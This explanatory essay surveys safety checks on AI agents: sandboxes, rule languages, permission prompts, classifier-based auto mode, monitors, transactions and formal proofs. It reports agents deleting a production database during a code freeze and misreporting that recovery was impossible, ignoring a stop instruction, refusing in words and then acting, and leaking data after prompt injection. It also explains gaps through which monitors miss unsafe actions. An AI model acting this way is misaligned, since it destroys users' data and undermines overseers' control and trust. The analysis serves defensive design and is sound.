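In Anthropic's tests, published in July 2026, no language model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Four months later, models could use one to do some useful work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. Each model had five practice attempts per task and was then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written.

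GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model succeeded in every attempt at walking the robot to its goal without moving a package. But across all the models, the robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

These scores measure ability more than safety. In the dishwasher task, success means the dish is in the rack and the robot's hands are clear of it. A robot that swung its elbow through the space where a person might stand could still get a full score.

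Saved code raises a different problem because the planner wrote some of the code that moves this robot, perhaps as recently as the practice session. This was not true of the bottom layer of Brooks's robots. Code that fails in a quarter of attempts would still have about a 24% chance of succeeding in all five practice attempts.

Language models are also beginning to outperform specialised motor policies. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, puts language models in the top two places, ahead of every specialised system, though it notes that robots are still slow. In October, 华尔街见闻 reported more mixed results. Four leading language models beat specialised policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four trailed one specialised policy at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised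 a cooking pot but gripped it badly until somebody told it to hold the handles.

If one model handles both planning and movement, there may no longer be a list of steps or a walking velocity for other software to check. Any check would then have to sit between the model's code and the motors. A speed or force limit still works there, but it cannot distinguish one resident's tablets from another's.

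## Checks on the actions of software agents

An agent that only edits files, sends messages or makes payments has no speed or force to limit. Developers have to control its tool calls instead, and they can do so in four main ways, each similar to something in robotics:

| What the check does | Example | Nearest robotic mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the call | Block a command that deletes a directory | Inhibition |
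| Changes the call | Limit a database query to 100 rows | Safety filter |
| Hands the decision over | Ask the user, or hold a payment for review | Fallback |
| Puts things out of reach | Give the agent no password for the live database | A physical barrier, such as a fence around a robot arm |

Changing the call is the hardest of these mechanisms to carry over from robotics, because software cannot scale down most tool calls the way it can reduce a robot's speed. Cutting a $500 payment to $300, for example, leaves the bill partly paid. The mechanism works only where a developer has defined a safer version of the same call, such as a query that returns fewer rows.

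### Keeping things out of reach

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs without network access by default. On a user's own computer, the operating system also confines it to a limited area, typically the current project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Engineers call this kind of barrier a *sandbox*. It works the same whether a dangerous command comes from a mistake or an attack, because it does not depend on judging the command.

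With a sandbox, the user also has to answer fewer questions, since the agent can act freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

The main drawback of a sandbox is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that developers have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that anything needing the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox also does not protect what is inside it, so an agent confined to a project folder can still delete the project.

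When a task requires access to something outside the sandbox, someone has to decide whether to allow it. In Codex, the agent asks for permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a second agent answers these requests instead of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. The sandbox therefore reduces how many actions need a decision, but the harder decisions remain.

### Fixed rules

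*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user.

AgentSpec offers four responses to a rule violation. It can stop the agent, which resembles inhibition in subsumption except that it ends the whole task. It can ask the user, as a fallback. It can run a preset action, much as a shield substitutes a permitted action for a forbidden one. It can also return the violation to the model, which then plans another step, similar to how a robot's sequencer requests a new plan.

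Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot, among other agents. Without the rules, the robot carried out dangerous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop, at rates of up to 79% depending on the category. With the rules it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs. The team judged 58 of these harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent.

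The team wrote these rules from descriptions of the same kinds of danger that appeared in the tests, so the results show that rules work well against dangers somebody has already described. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the cases caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of o1's rules protected only the files named in the examples. Another banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

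Another limit is that such rules typically inspect the pending call and, at most, a flag set earlier in the session (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that takes the whole history into account. The developer specifies the permitted sequences of calls, and a new call goes ahead only if the history plus that call matches the start of a permitted sequence.

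Suppose an agent has to look up a customer, create an invoice and email it to the address in the customer's record. A Sapien policy can store the address when the agent reads it and compare it with the recipient when the agent sends the email. The agent can't send the invoice to a different address, and it can't send anything before the invoice exists. A developer could add the same comparison to an AgentSpec condition, but would have to code it by hand.

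AgentSpec allows any action its rules do not catch, whereas Sapien allows only what its policy permits. Refusing by default protects better against unforeseen dangers, but it also blocks legitimate work that nobody anticipated. To make policies more flexible, Sapien lets developers leave gaps that the system fills with generated policies during the run. Developers can also write conditions in plain language for a language model to judge. Both features bring back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules are meant to remove.

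Many of the rules that developers want cannot be written as exact checks. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines whether Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce developers' plain-language security rules. An automatic classifier matched 16.6% of the rules to a control, but only about a third of those matches were correct by the standard of human reviewers. For instance, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns do not inspect. Without an enforceable control, such a rule works only if the model follows it.

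### How often people simply approve

When the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, the agent usually asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and at one point replaced an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unlike a tired reviewer, a Simplex fallback should work as well on its fiftieth activation as on its first.

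The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own systems would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automatic reviewer the default. But the result is consistent with interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time.

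*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected from an agent's overreach if they set rules in advance. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

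| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model, which referred doubtful actions to the user | 10 | 54% |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

In that group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so those that went ahead had the user's approval. Standing rules did worst because people chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

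Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested but harmless call. The difference between standing rules and the model's review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Even so, people who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones, in a session of only 18 prompts.

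### A classifier in place of the user

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they may have little control over. Claude Code's reviewer is called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in one popular code editor.

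Auto mode treats three kinds of action differently:

- Actions that only read or search files go ahead without a check.
- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files, lets the user review them later.
- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a second model that decides whether to block the action.

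The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the results because a web page or file might contain hidden instructions. However, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

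The check has two stages. A quick one gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go on to a careful one, which reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions:

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
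| Quick check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, the quick check would flag 850 of 10,000 ordinary calls, and the careful check would clear all but 40 of those. If a careful check takes 20 times as much compute as a quick one, checking a call takes on average 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 times the compute of a quick check, compared with 20 times if every call gets the careful check.

The saving comes with more misses because the careful check can cancel the quick check's alarms but cannot raise its own. It cannot catch dangers that the quick check missed, and here it also wrongly cleared about one in nine of the real dangers it received. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

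In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Codex's reviewer also has to judge authorisation, since OpenAI lets it approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them.

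When auto mode blocks an action, it also instructs the agent to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. Unlike MCAS on the Lion Air aircraft, auto mode has a limit on repeated interventions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually, and if no user is present, the run ends.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for auto mode on 128 requests, most of them deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" when some of them belong to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions.

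One reason is that more than a third of the actions that changed anything were file edits, which never reach the classifier. If the agent could not find the command for cancelling a job, it could edit the file that listed the jobs and delete the entry. This is like wiring a halt reflex to a robot's wheels but not to its arm. Of the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. The share of tasks the agent finished safely rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

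The test probably exaggerates the file-edit problem, because Ji and colleagues put the operational records inside the project folder, where edits go unchecked. In Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A classifier's miss rate therefore means little without a description of the actions tested.

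Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, for example about unsaved work that a command could destroy. It also found that, among real sessions its safety system had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic says each call requires a small number of extra tokens, the units of text a model processes, but gives no figure for the delay.

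### Checks that run alongside the agent

A check that runs before every action makes the agent wait. If it takes three seconds and the agent makes 200 calls, the waiting adds ten minutes. Running the check at the same time as the action avoids this delay, but the alarm then has to arrive before the harm is done. If both start together, the check prevents the harm only when

*t*_check + *t*_stop < *t*_harm

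where *t*_check is the time needed to raise the alarm, *t*_stop is the time needed to halt the action, and *t*_harm is the time until the damage is complete. Suppose the alarm takes three seconds and stopping takes one more. If the agent deletes a database table in 0.2 seconds, the table has been gone for almost four seconds by the time anything stops. If it deletes 10,000 emails at 20 a second, the whole job takes more than eight minutes, and the alarm saves all but 80 of them.

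The alarm also needs a way to stop the agent without relying on the model. Yan describes an agent that a safety researcher had told to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Shutting down the program or cancelling its password would not have required the model to follow an instruction. Deep Space 1 had such a control, a small program that could cut the Remote Agent off from the spacecraft.

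When an agent in Claude Code delegates part of a job to a second agent, a classifier reviews all the second agent's actions after it finishes and before the first agent receives the results. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but does not discard them. The warning may stop the first agent from relying on the results, but it can't undo what the second agent has already done, such as sending an email.

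Another check scans the result of each call for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. In tests by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, no attack using hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with the checks turned off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models.

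It is reasonable to run a check while the agent acts if the user can undo the action, such as editing a file under version control. A payment, or a deletion without a backup, needs a check beforehand. Developers can also make an irreversible action reversible, for example by holding outgoing email for a minute or moving deleted files to a trash folder, so that a slow check has time to finish.

### Does safety require three layers?

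Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs separate checks at three stages, and illustrate them with a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot sets off, the *user layer* checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies, and rejects a visit during rest hours. Once sensor data is available, the *operational layer* checks whether the robot may act in the current situation, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, the *functional layer* limits the force of its arm.

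They define the system as safe when all three layers do their jobs. If the probabilities of this are *p*_U, *p*_O and *p*_F, then

P(safe) ≥ *p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2

The worst case is that the layers never fail at the same time, because then their failure probabilities add up. With illustrative reliabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the sum is 0.23, so the probability that the system is safe is at least 0.77, whether or not the layers fail independently. One weak layer can lower this bound sharply. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62, and raising both of the others to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

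If engineers can measure how well each layer works on the plans that earlier layers have approved, they can multiply the three conditional probabilities to get the exact probability that all three layers work. In the example, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86, which still means about one failure in seven cases. Bensalem and colleagues describe these numbers as illustrative and acknowledge that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate them for language-model agents. Engineers would also have to re-estimate them whenever they changed the model.

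The paper mistakenly presents a second formula as a tighter lower bound. The formula is an upper bound, because it adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together without correcting for all three failing at once. It gives 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826 from the same figures. The error does not affect the simpler bound or the argument for three layers.

That argument rests on three assumptions:

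- The system must check the user's intent before execution begins, without observing the world.
- It can check whether the situation permits the action only after observing that situation.
- It can check whether the execution is safe only while the execution is taking place.

Bensalem and colleagues' assumptions imply almost directly that checks have to happen at three different times. Their proof considers every way of merging two of the stages and concludes that each merger either breaks an assumption or recreates the separate stages inside one component. The second possibility weakens the word "required" in the paper's title, because a single program that checked at three different times would count as three layers with hidden boundaries. They say they are not claiming that a single layer is logically impossible. They want explicit boundaries so that engineers can test and measure each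 layer separately, which is a good reason to build three layers but does not make them necessary.

The assumptions also suit robots better than software agents. In tests by Ji and colleagues, whether the user had authorised the agent to cancel a job depended on who owned the job, so a monitor had to inspect the system before it could judge the user's intent. Bensalem and colleagues justify checking intent first on the grounds that physical actions are generally irreversible, but a user can undo many file edits. A single payment either goes through or does not, so there may be nothing to correct partway through, and an agent that only makes payments might need just two stages.

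### The deletion of a production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, of the software business SaaStr, was building a program with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted his production database, which held the live data.

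Both of Lemkin's instructions were only text for the model to read, and no separate software enforced them. A fixed rule that blocked every deletion during the freeze would have stopped the agent if it detected the command, but a rule that searched for particular words might have missed the same deletion inside a script. Making the database read-only during the freeze would have been more reliable, because the database itself would have rejected any change.

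An approval prompt would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse the deletion. He had asked to see every change, so he might well have read the prompt, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A classifier like the one in auto mode would probably have blocked the deletion, because the freeze was in the user's messages and the action was plainly destructive. However, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A check that ran alongside the agent could easily have acted too late to stop the deletion.

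Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". This separation is a barrier. If an agent working on the development copy has no connection to the live data, no command it runs can delete that data, so no monitor has to detect the dangerous command. But somebody still has to transfer finished changes to production, and a destructive change could get through then. Transfers are much rarer than tool calls, so a person is more likely to review each one properly.

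Lemkin also had a fallback after the deletion, because the data could be restored. The agent told him that restoring it would not work, but he recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data. Users therefore need a way to see and use their backups without going through the agent.

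## What counts as unsafe for a software agent

A robot's monitor can usually detect danger from the present state. For the robot driving towards a wall, distance and speed were enough, regardless of how it had got there. Suppose a software agent is about to delete a folder called "drafts". The command is right if the folder belongs to the user, who has asked for a tidy-up, but if the folder holds a colleague's only copy of a report, the same command would destroy it. The command is also wrong if the user promised yesterday to keep the folder until Friday, and the computer may have no record of that promise.

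A safe set for digital actions has to account for the contents of files and accounts, who owns them, what the user has allowed and what the agent has already done. Software can look up a file's owner and record the agent's actions, but it cannot look up a spoken agreement that nobody recorded.

### Fifty small payments

Suppose a company lets its agent make any payment under $100 without asking. The agent makes fifty payments of $90 and spends $4,500. Each payment is under the limit, so a check that keeps no record of earlier payments allows all fifty.

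A running total fixes this. If *S* is what the agent has spent in the last 24 hours and *a* is the next payment, the rule could be

*S* + *a* ≤ $500

Five payments of $90 bring the total to $450. A sixth would make it $540, so the check blocks it. Because the state now includes the total, it again contains enough information for the decision. Gat kept stored information away from reactive controllers because it goes out of date, but this total stays accurate as long as every payment passes through the counter.

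The counter can still fail. If it resets at midnight, the agent can spend $450 just before and another $450 just after. If ten agents each have their own counter, they can spend $4,500 between them. Even a shared counter fails if two agents read it at the same moment. If both read a total of $360 and each spends the $90 that appears to remain, the total becomes $540. The software has to check the total and reserve the money in one uninterruptible step, for the same reason that the Remote Agent's code needed a critical section.

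A counter also tracks only what its designers chose to count. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a spending limit, which would not stop an agent from extracting a set of records through many small queries. The paper also suggests watching for trends, such as a growing number of data sources or a rising share of actions that need special permission.

### Tracing where data came from

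Some harm comes from how different steps combine, not from a total that builds up across them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and is allowed to send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name is ordinary, but sending the report is forbidden because it contains the invoice rows copied in several steps earlier.

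The monitor records which files each new file came from, and assumes a new file may contain anything the agent read to make it. Before the agent sends the report, the monitor compares this history with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It caught 69 of 80 violations of this kind, but only 16 of 80 without the history. When the software blocked every action with a verdict of violation or unknown, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

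A correct summary also comes from the raw rows, so a rule based only on a file's origins would block the file the user wanted. The monitor also has to work out how the agent made the file, which is harder than recording what the agent read.

Hossain and colleagues also asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the harmful ones. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the earlier steps approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts in a display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, and approved 24.2%. Only 20 people used each display, so the difference between the log and the linked display could be chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, but a typical decision with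 the log or the linked display took at least twice as long as with an ordinary prompt.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that tries to predict violations. After each step it rates the risk by how much data the agent has exposed, how powerful its tools are and how reversible its actions are. It then uses a *Markov chain*, a set of probabilities for moving from one risk level to another. Suppose an agent at some level has a 60% chance of staying there at each step, a 30% chance of finishing safely and a 10% chance of a violation. The chance that the task eventually ends in a violation is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%.

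The monitor detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. If one task in a hundred led to a violation, about 12 of every 13 warnings would be false. At that rate, it would be better to respond to a warning with a closer check than with an automatic stop.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A monitor might also look for danger in what the agent writes. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acted as they said they would. Each model could read files, write files and run code for up to ten turns. The software logged destructive commands but did not block them.

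One of the four tasks was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Two were dilemmas, one in which the agent had to change a hospital waiting list to save a child and one in which it had to inflate a company's profits to save jobs. The last was a harmless request for an average profit.

Six of the seven models said they would not delete the record, but four of those six then used their tools. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the patient file several times, and then tried to run code to delete the record. Yu and colleagues call this *safety drift*. Their scoring rule counts any tool call on this task as a failure, so the four may include agents that only read the file.

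They use *operational hallucination* for an agent that keeps repeating actions that no longer fit the state of the task. They counted a run if it contained at least three identical tool calls in a row:

| Task | Runs | Runs with repeated calls |
|---|---|---|
| The two dilemmas | 14 | 5 |
| Deleting the record | 7 | 3 |
| Average profit | 7 | 1 |

In the one harmless run that counted, the agent calculated the correct average and then recalculated it until it ran out of turns.

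Each model attempted each task once, for 28 runs in total, and Yu and colleagues describe the work as pilot-scale. The results show that such failures happened in older models, but not how common they are now. Bensalem and colleagues cite a larger test of sixteen agents with a similar gap between the safety scores for content (68.4%) and behaviour (30.4%).

Yu and colleagues propose a layer between the model and its tools that compares each call with the agent's earlier refusals, tracks progress and can end the run. When they replayed the logs of the runs with safety drift, the layer flagged every run before the first change to a file. This is weak evidence, because they reused the detection logic of the program that had scored the runs. They have not tested the layer on a working agent.

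Repeating a calculation wastes a little computing time, but repeating a payment could cost as much as the fifty payments of $90. A limit of three identical calls would stop both. It would also stop an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished, so the limit has to depend on what the call does.

### When stopping does the damage

Suppose an agent moves $500 between two accounts by debiting one and then crediting the other. If a monitor halts the agent between the two steps, the money has left the first account but has not reached the second. This state is not recoverable if the only fallback is to stop, because a half-finished transfer must be completed or reversed. The Cruise robotaxi, by contrast, could have stayed where it was.

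If both accounts are in one database, programmers can put the two steps in a *transaction*, so that the database applies both changes or neither. An agent's task often involves several companies' systems, which don't share a database. *POLAR* (2026) describes how developers have adapted the Saga pattern, from 1987, to this problem. Each step has a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment, and after a failure the software runs these actions in reverse order. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the principle to an agent's whole task, which becomes final only if it meets its conditions.

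Compensation cannot recall an email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore treat actions differently according to whether anyone can undo them. Their example is an agent that books a hotel, a flight and a car and then sends a confirmation:

| Action | While the task is running | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Book a hotel | Book it at once | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
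| Change a local file | Keep the change as a draft | Discard the draft |
| Send the confirmation | Hold it back | Never send it |

If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email. In a test of irreversible messages, it correctly blocked 500 and released the other 500. Another test deliberately made 30% of tool calls fail, far more than in normal use. Atomix completed 57% of the retail tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind, while six alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. Restoring the agent from a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, but that method cannot hold back an email.

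This protection depends on somebody classifying each action correctly. If a developer mislabels an email as reversible, Atomix sends it at once. Mohammadi and colleagues also acknowledge that a task may end with irreversible actions on two outside systems, and that the first may succeed before the second fails. A transfer can then still be left half-finished at the last step.

*Cordon* (2026) also holds back actions that affect the outside world. It makes reversible changes in a separate copy and checks the task as a whole before releasing anything. It would then check the fifty payments together, and the invoice rows together with the email that carries them. But an agent that needs a reply to its email before it can continue cannot wait until the end of the task to send that email.

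Restoring a backup repairs the data but does not always undo the consequences. If an agent deletes an order and the warehouse never ships the parcel, restoring the order a week later does not get the parcel delivered on time. Restoring last night's backup also erases everyone else's work since then. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that payments and messages often cannot be literally undone, and that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any way to reverse changes.

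The remaining option is to delay an irreversible step. Holding a payment for a day gives a company time to compare it with the invoice and the running total, but the delay helps only if someone makes the comparison.

### More time to check

A robot's monitor has to be fast because the robot keeps moving during the check. The monitor on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum ran every two milliseconds. But if a software agent proposes to pay a bill due in 30 days, a monitor could spend an hour comparing the bill with the contract, trying the payment on a copy of the accounts and checking with the person who ordered the goods.

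A check on a software agent can therefore often be slower and more thorough than the agent itself. This reverses the usual arrangement in robots, where a quick, simple component overrules a slower, more complex one. Engineers accept crude reflexes in robots partly because there is no time for anything better, but much office work allows that time. Slow checks still cost money and frustrate people, but delaying a bill's payment to check it does not make the bill more dangerous.

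Live services are an exception because delay can itself do harm. An online shop that is down loses sales during every minute of checking, and an intruder can keep copying customer data during a review. One approach is to act quickly and keep a way to undo the action. STRATUS, a system that *POLAR* discusses, makes each repair as a separate transaction and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep it. This approach works much better for a changed setting than for a deletion, unless there is a copy of the deleted data.

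When many agents act at once, software can also change while a check is running. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, and other agents change the relevant file at random, once an hour on average. The chance that the file is unchanged when the check ends is *e*^(−1/6), or about 85%. With 20 changes an hour, it is under 4%. An approval would then nearly always refer to an old version of the file, which is the first weakness Gat found in sense-plan-act.

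To keep an agent from acting on outdated information, Atomix records what the agent read and cancels its task if an earlier task has since changed that data. But with 20 changes an hour, an agent that had to repeat a ten-minute check each time would need about 28 attempts on average. Locking the file would avoid the repeats but make all the other agents wait. For many tasks, it is better to do the long check once and then, just before acting, quickly recheck the few facts that matter, such as the account balance.

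### Safe sets for narrow tasks

Some researchers reply that a useful agent rarely needs a general definition of harm. A shop's refund agent could issue a refund only if the order belongs to the customer, the customer bought the goods in the last 30 days, the shop has not already refunded the goods, and the refund is no more than the price paid. The shop can check all four conditions in its records, and it probably already has similar rules for its human staff.

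Some evidence supports this view. Agent-C translates rules about the order of actions into logic and enforces them as the model produces its output. Bensalem and colleagues report that it achieved perfect conformance in retail and airline tests. VeriGuard, which formally verifies its policies in advance and then runs a light monitor, reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. Bensalem and colleagues call specification-driven checks a genuine advance, but argue that both systems cover only the user's intent and the relevant policies.

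Perfect conformance means the agent never broke the rules it had. A customer who sends back an empty box satisfies all four refund rules. The shop can add a fifth rule requiring staff to inspect the goods, but only after somebody has thought of the trick.

The agent also has to recognise when a request falls outside its narrow task. Bensalem and colleagues propose defining an operating domain, the range of conditions for which engineers have certified the system. For a software agent, these conditions could include the time of day, who may authorise what, and which information is private. If a customer asks the refund agent to redirect someone else's parcel, the request is outside the domain, and the agent should pass it to a person.

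The reply is convincing for clerical work with settled rules, such as refunds and payments from a fixed list. It is much weaker for an assistant with access to everything on somebody's computer, because nobody has written the rules for that job and many of them would depend on agreements like the one about the drafts folder.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries establish

Even a complete set of rules gives no protection if the program that enforces them has a bug. Proving that a program lacks a certain kind of bug used to take experts years, but with AI it takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026)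 says the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic turned existing tests into mathematical statements that the compiled programs finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way.

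Testing could never cover so many cases. An input of just one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible values, far more than any computer could try.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models suit proof writing because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a monitor with an exact safe set, since a proof either follows the rules of logic or does not. This makes proofs easier to judge than most of an agent's other actions. The checker can also run for as long as necessary, and a rejected proof harms nobody.

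The guarantee covers single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, running on mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that proving facts about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but the models of the processor and Linux still have to be right. He would like people to state which properties of a program they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified software".

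Code can provably meet its specification and still cause harm that the specification does not cover. For example, a company's payment program that has been proven never to crash could still pay a supplier twice. The company could add a requirement that every debit has a matching credit, which would also rule out transfers interrupted partway, but a payment to the wrong supplier would meet that requirement. Requiring an approved supplier and a matching invoice would catch most wrong payments, but not the payment of a false invoice from an approved supplier. Whether the company owes the money depends on what arrived at its warehouse, which cannot be established by a proof about the program.

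A specification can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test that starts from 3ˣ = 5 and falsely concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). An AI system translated this into formal language with *x* as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. Similarly, a company could prove that every payment to an unlisted supplier has a manager's approval because a fault has put every supplier on the list, leaving no such payments to check.

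Tolmach and Klaus also cite a system in which 89.5% of the formal statements passed the computer's basic checks but only 60.5% matched the intended meaning. They write for a verification company, which benefits if customers think specifications need experts, but anyone can check the powers-of-three example.

People can write richer specifications when they already agree on what the software should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, matches the published standard. There is no such standard for tidying a folder. Keles argues more generally that correctness becomes harder to define as software gets closer to its users.

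Language models may also help find the missing rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break a program's unwritten rules but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The simplest of four ways of using language models to find such bugs worked best. Somebody still has to decide whether the company wants a rule that a model suggests.

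For an agent that makes payments, a useful proof would show that its spending can never exceed $500 in 24 hours, regardless of how many copies are running or the order in which their requests arrive. This would go beyond the October proofs, which did not cover programs that do several things at once. It would rule out the error in which two agents read the same total, but the company would still have to decide whether $500 is the right limit.

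## Can the monitor be independent of the planner?

A spending limit of $500 a day works regardless of why the agent proposed a payment. A monitor that judges whether each payment is legitimate is less secure, because whatever misled the agent may mislead the monitor too. A forged invoice that looks genuine to the agent may well look genuine to a second model that reads it. The case for letting a monitor overrule a planner assumes that the two usually fail at different times.

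### One cause, two failures

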